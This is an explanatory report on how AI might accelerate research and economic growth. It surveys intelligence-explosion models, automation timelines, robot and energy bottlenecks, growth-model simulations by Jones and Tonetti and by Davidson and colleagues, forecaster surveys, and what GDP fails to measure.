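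A one-time doubling in the speed of AI research would be important, but Patel's forecast depends on the speed continuing to rise. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli works out the conditions under which this could happen with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Both capability and efficiency have to improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

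Faster progress in AI's efficiency can't make up for slow progress in its capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each.

Tadepalli measures capability and efficiency by their returns. A return is the number of times a quantity doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. For capability, that quantity is the most research possible with unlimited AI labour, given the tasks that still need people. Research keeps accelerating only if both returns are above one. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52).

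With a return of 1.07, twice as much research lets the same chips supply about 2.1 times as much research labour, slightly more than the next doubling requires. With a return of 0.45, they would supply only 1.4 times as much, and progress would slow down. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in every input, the acceleration sustained itself 49 percent of the time. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

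The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so 49 percent is probably too high if experiments are the scarce input. It also assumes that companies buy no more chips, although they are buying many more every year.

### How soon?

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two people who disagree about this. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Kokotajlo thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI needing far more data than people do would soon disappear. Unless companies slow down substantially, Kokotajlo sees an over 50 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

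Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can improve itself by many orders of magnitude with roughly fixed amounts of computing power and data. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent, judging the evidence too thin to consider such a loop likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

One year of faster progress at one company is consistent with both views, since one doubling may or may not lead to another. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude's share could rise quickly while it takes over routine work, then level off when the remaining tasks require judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is much worse than skilled people at choosing what to work on.

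That gap may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because a person had chosen badly in every case, the test shows that Claude has improved but not that its judgment is better than a researcher's. Recent forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

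### From software to robots, factories and energy

Suppose Kokotajlo is right and AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. It could design a better battery or robot, but somebody would still have to build it. At first the AI could direct human workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They thought fully automated factories using existing physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year.

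A copy a year would be a sharp break with the past. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, a little more than twice as many as ten years earlier. The most encouraging precedent is American production of military aircraft in the Second World War, which rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average. The United States had car factories to convert and a government willing to pay almost any price.

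The table shows how many general-purpose robots the world would have if factories made a million in the first year and none wore out. For comparison, the world has roughly 3.6 billion workers.

| Yearly production doubles every | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31 million | 1,020 million |
| 2 years | 11 million | 75 million |
| 10 years | 6 million | 14 million |

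Even in the fastest case, there is less than one robot for every hundred workers after five years, and half of the billion robots arrive in the tenth year. If production reached a million robots in 2030, they might begin to have a large effect on world output in the late 2030s. This would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but it is consistent with Moll and Imas's view that growth above 10 percent is very unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The effect could come sooner, because one robot might do the work of several people.

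The robots first have to be good enough to be worth making. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Building a factory or repairing a pump is much harder, and there is no dataset comparable to the internet from which robots could learn these jobs. Better AI might learn from far fewer examples or practise in simulations, but simulations leave out some of what happens in a real plant.

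Doubling every year also requires owners to reinvest heavily. Suppose factories worth $100 billion can make $50 billion of new machines and buildings a year, after paying for materials. If they make nothing else, they double in a little under two years. If half of their output goes to consumers, doubling takes about three years. AI could shorten both doubling times by designing cheaper factories, and by Wright's law robots would get cheaper as companies made more of them. If the cost of a robot fell 20 percent with each doubling of total production to date, the last robots in the fastest case would cost about a tenth as much as the first million.

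Electricity supply would have to grow as well. If each robot used 500 watts on average, a billion of them would need 500 gigawatts, about as much electricity as the United States uses. Supplying them is possible, since the world's solar capacity has doubled roughly every three years. But the robots would compete with data centres for power, and new transmission lines can take a decade to plan and build.

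AI research itself depends on chips, and new chip factories can take years to start production. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, at the rates Genewein and colleagues use. Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that might limit AI progress, though it doesn't think a stall is likely. AI may get around a shortage of chips by improving software, which is a good place to start because it doesn't require a factory.

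Some waiting would remain even with plenty of robots. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's example that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use before those decades have passed. Regulators approve drugs sooner than that, but if trials and review still took eight years, a drug that a superintelligence designed in 2030 would reach patients in 2038.

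## What do growth models predict when reasoning becomes cheap?

The price of reasoning could fall to almost nothing while most of the other things an economy needs stayed as scarce as before. Growth models can estimate how much richer a country would then become.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Charles Jones (2026) asked how much richer Americans would be if they had an infinite amount of software. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and Americans would be only about 2 percent richer. Hospitals, for example, would have all the software they wanted but no more nurses or beds.

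Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general formula. If one kind of work accounts for a share s of GDP, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else, an unlimited supply of it multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When the share s is small, output rises by about σ/(1 − σ) times s. At σ = 1/2 this equals s, which gives the 2 percent for software. The formula for the direct gain in Benjamin Jones's model of research is the same, with σ = 1/2 corresponding to θ = −1.

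We can apply it to mathematics too. American universities spend roughly $1 billion a year on research in mathematics and statistics, according to National Science Foundation surveys. That is about 0.003 percent of GDP, or $3 per American. The table compares this with software and cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all paid work, or a third of GDP.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 1/2 | Gain at σ = 3/4 |
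|---|---|---|---|---|
| University research in mathematics | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The gain from cognitive work depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 every gain in the table would be infinite. The figures also exclude anything that the people who used to do the work could produce in other jobs. If programmers and their equipment moved to other work of equal value, output would rise by up to another 2 percent in the software example. For cognitive work, the extra gain could be up to 50 percent, but office workers can't all quickly retrain as nurses and electricians.

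The gain for mathematics is tiny at any of these values. Companies and government laboratories also do mathematical research, but even if the true total were ten times as large, the gain at σ = 1/2 would be only 0.03 percent.

However, the formula treats a theorem as something people buy and enjoy, like a haircut. Research is valuable mainly because it makes lasting improvements to how people do other work. To add even 0.1 percentage points to one year's growth, mathematics would have to create about $30 billion of new yearly output, thirty times what universities spend on mathematics. That gain is possible, but it would have to come from engineers, chemists or programmers using the results.

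### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti use a model in which producing anything requires many tasks:

output = Z × (sum over tasks of α × y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

y = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × workers

Here y is how much of a task gets done, α is the task's importance, and Z covers other influences on productivity. A company can use machines or people for a task, whichever costs less. But when σ is below one, it can't make up for a missing task by doing more of another.

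They set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below one. They also point to what businesses pay for computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it became cheap and abundant. That share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but then fell to about 3 percent. The figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may have reversed the fall.

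In this model, total factor productivity grows at a baseline rate plus a boost from machines:

growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

For American business between 1950 and 2023, the estimates are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. The baseline of −0.1 covers Z and people's own improvement at a given task. A value near zero is plausible, since a graduate without a computer probably inverts a matrix no faster today than in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

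Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but companies had never given them new tasks. The old tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have made little difference. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred.

An AI that proves theorems faster every year is like a better machine for a task that machines already do. If the historical pattern holds, AI will raise growth much more by learning to do new kinds of work than by proving theorems faster.

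The 87 percent figure is rough, though. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated. Across business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually advanced half as fast, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, too small to support the conclusion. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation would have removed at least 57 percent of the growth.

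### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Companies spend part of their output on finding new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, so companies can spend more on research.

In one simulation where machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

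In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That can't happen in reality, so something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, would have to slow growth before then. The paper is preliminary, and in newer simulations that Charles Jones showed in the talk, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

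Even the fast simulation doesn't end this way if some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti's possible examples include running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused dementia patient overnight. If 3 percent of tasks are like this, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at them. In the slow simulation, it would take about 75 years for growth figures to show whether such tasks exist.

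The slow simulation is also closer to very fast growth than it looks. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly new ideas raise output and so lead to more research. This number has to exceed one for growth to explode, and it is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though only in the distant future. Slightly faster automation would push the number above one, so the model is stronger evidence that an acceleration would be gradual than that it would be small.

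### Is the assumed pace too slow?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticized an earlier version of the paper for assuming that a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey argued that real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. This is a good objection, and the model's assumption seems hard to defend. But companies have always had this incentive, so the historical pace of automation already includes its effect. To exceed that pace, AI would have to make the search for ways around bottlenecks more successful than it has been.

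The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that mainly improves itself. In the model, research works as it did before, with ideas becoming harder to find at the same rate. Coey thinks AI may change this by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. AI research at Anthropic provides some evidence for this in one field.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number grows as companies invest in AI. In the equations, they would just be another kind of machine. They would raise growth much more only if they could take over tasks that machines haven't been able to do, or improved faster than other machines.

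The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Past machines were usually built for one job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time. A general-purpose AI could learn many jobs at once, including physical ones if it had capable robots. If such robots arrived around 2030, human labour might stop being the scarce input, and the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks (σ) would matter much less. The historical data contain no comparable change. But factories would first have to make enough of these robots, which would probably take most of a decade even if production doubled every year.

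### When can growth explode despite bottlenecks?

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reach a much more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), using a model in which research in one industry helps research in others. Ideas tend to get harder to find, but better technology makes research more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to finding ideas.

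If AI took over the same share of tasks in every industry, including research, 13 percent would be enough to cause a growth explosion, and 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has shown much weaker diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

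These figures assume an elasticity of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, say they consider bottlenecks important and describe their result as "a statement about possibility". Korinek now works at Anthropic, though he did this research at the University of Virginia. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes another model, whose default simulation shows that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks.

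When σ is below one, each human task that machines don't take over becomes more of an obstacle as the others get cheaper. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can explode anyway if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. We can get a sense of how fast from Jones and Tonetti's equations. If machines' share of income stays constant, output per worker grows at about

baseline + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When a task goes to machines, the people who did it can move to the tasks that are still scarce. Since 1950, x has averaged 1.7 percent, which gives growth of −0.1 + 1.7/0.7 = 2.3 percent a year. The table shows what faster rates would give with the same σ of 0.3.

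| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to automate half of them | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (average since 1950) | 41 years | 2.3% a year |
| 3.4% | 20 years | 4.8% a year |
| 7% | 10 years | 10% a year |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% a year |

If x stays constant, growth stays constant too. Growth explodes only if x keeps rising, so that machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Solving mathematical problems faster raises x only if the same abilities, or the better AI they help create, let machines do work that people still do.

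The table also assumes that machines at the automated tasks improve quickly and that companies can build enough of them.

### Does the growth have to come from research?

AI may raise growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made this argument in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The argument starts from how much research has contributed to growth in the past.

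American labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to company-funded research. Epoch AI adds about the same for public research, citing work by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, for a total of about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. Much of the rest came from practice, better management and the spread of existing knowledge.

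Benjamin Jones calculated that AI would make research at most 2.25 times as productive if machines became perfect at the tasks they already do. That would raise research's contribution to annual growth from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. If AI instead did as much ordinary work as the whole present workforce, growth would rise more. Epoch AI puts the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6, so doubling labour would multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

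Epoch AI probably understates the role of research. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has made it better, and without new technology they would eventually run out of profitable things to buy. In a standard growth model, counting the investment that research makes worthwhile would raise research's contribution from 0.4 to almost 0.7 points, or about a third of the total. Epoch AI accepts that the wider benefits of research may be larger than the official figures show. But it estimates that even if we attributed all growth in total factor productivity to research, a given percentage increase in research would raise output only about half as much as the same increase in labour.

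It also argues that AI won't automate science first and everything else later, because most research jobs require more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judges that six require only reasoning, including just one of the five most important. An AI that could do the other eight could probably do many ordinary jobs as well. Mathematics is an exception because nearly all of the work is reasoning.

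If Epoch AI is right, large growth could come from AI doing ordinary work, so a slow path from theorem to product would matter less for growth than the bottleneck argument implies. The results in mathematics would then matter mainly as fairly weak evidence of how well AI can do that work.

### What do forecasters expect?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

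Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, recommend thinking first about how rich people will be in 15 years. Being twice as rich by then takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Growth theory allows either one. A textbook model can produce a short explosion if machines replace enough labour, since extra machines then no longer lose value for lack of people to work with them. But Moll and Imas think such models depend on five assumptions that probably won't all be true:

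1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The bottleneck argument also applies to spending. When AI makes something almost free, people tend to spend more of their income on things that remain scarce, such as land or another person's attention. The fast-growing sectors then make up a smaller share of the economy.

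If each of the five assumptions independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. If Epoch AI is right, explosive progress in research may not be necessary. The risk of cyberattacks, though, follows from the same logic as the bottlenecks. As Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an attacker can do great damage to a chain by breaking a single link.

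Moll and Imas have also bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12 percent, which is within the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei has suggested. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

A large survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found much lower expectations. The median answer was growth of 2.5 percent a year in every group: economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a strong forecasting record and the general public. The experts expected growth of about 4 percent in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

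Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that, in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That probability may look too low after the results in mathematics, but even if economists were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast would rise by only about a percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

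| Forecast or simulation | Annual growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as before | 2.5% | 2075 |
| Karger and colleagues, median answer | 2.5% | 2030 |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | about 4% | by 2050 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as computers do | nearly 10% | 2040 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | no date given |
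| Davidson and colleagues, no bottlenecks | no limit | within six years |

The formula for output per worker implies that growth of 4 to 5 percent would require machines to take over the remaining human tasks about twice as fast as they have since 1950, and growth of 10 to 15 percent would require four to six times the speed. The baseline of Moll and Imas is therefore already a clear break with the past. It requires a smaller acceleration than AI companies' figures for programming and research show, but those figures cover work that people do on computers. Nobody has yet measured a similar acceleration across the whole economy.

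### What GDP leaves out

AI could also make people much better off without raising GDP by the same amount. GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services. If a free chatbot answers a question that a lawyer would have charged $100 to answer, the client is better off, but GDP falls by $100 unless someone spends the money on something else. In a Clark Center poll of leading economists on AI and growth, José Scheinkman of Columbia University said the measured effect would depend on how statisticians treat free goods and changes in quality.

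Health is probably the largest omission from GDP. If a drug gives people five more healthy years, GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for it and any extra work the patients do, but not the value of the years themselves. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2003 that longer lives had been worth about as much to Americans during the twentieth century as all the growth in their consumption. If AI led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, GDP would leave out most of the benefit.

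American statisticians count research as investment and generally value it at what it cost to produce. A proof that takes a mathematician four months therefore adds much more to GDP than the same proof produced by an AI for $110. If AI replaced expensive research with cheaper research of equal quality, measured investment could fall.

Some attempts to correct for these problems go too far. A study quoted in the newsletter *AI oversight is difficult* estimates that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and was growing 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. That rate reflects how quickly the price of a given amount of AI work is falling. But getting 27 times as many answers from a chatbot doesn't make someone 27 times better off, just as having a hundred million times more transistors than in the 1970s hasn't made people a hundred million times more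 productive.

GDP also left out much of the benefit of earlier inventions. Penicillin saved many lives and cost very little by 1949, so its effect on GDP was small compared with its value. Unmeasured gains from AI are therefore a reason to expect living standards to rise more than measured growth, but they don't show that living standards are rising faster than in the past. To find out whether they are, we would have to measure the gains that GDP missed from older technologies in the same way.
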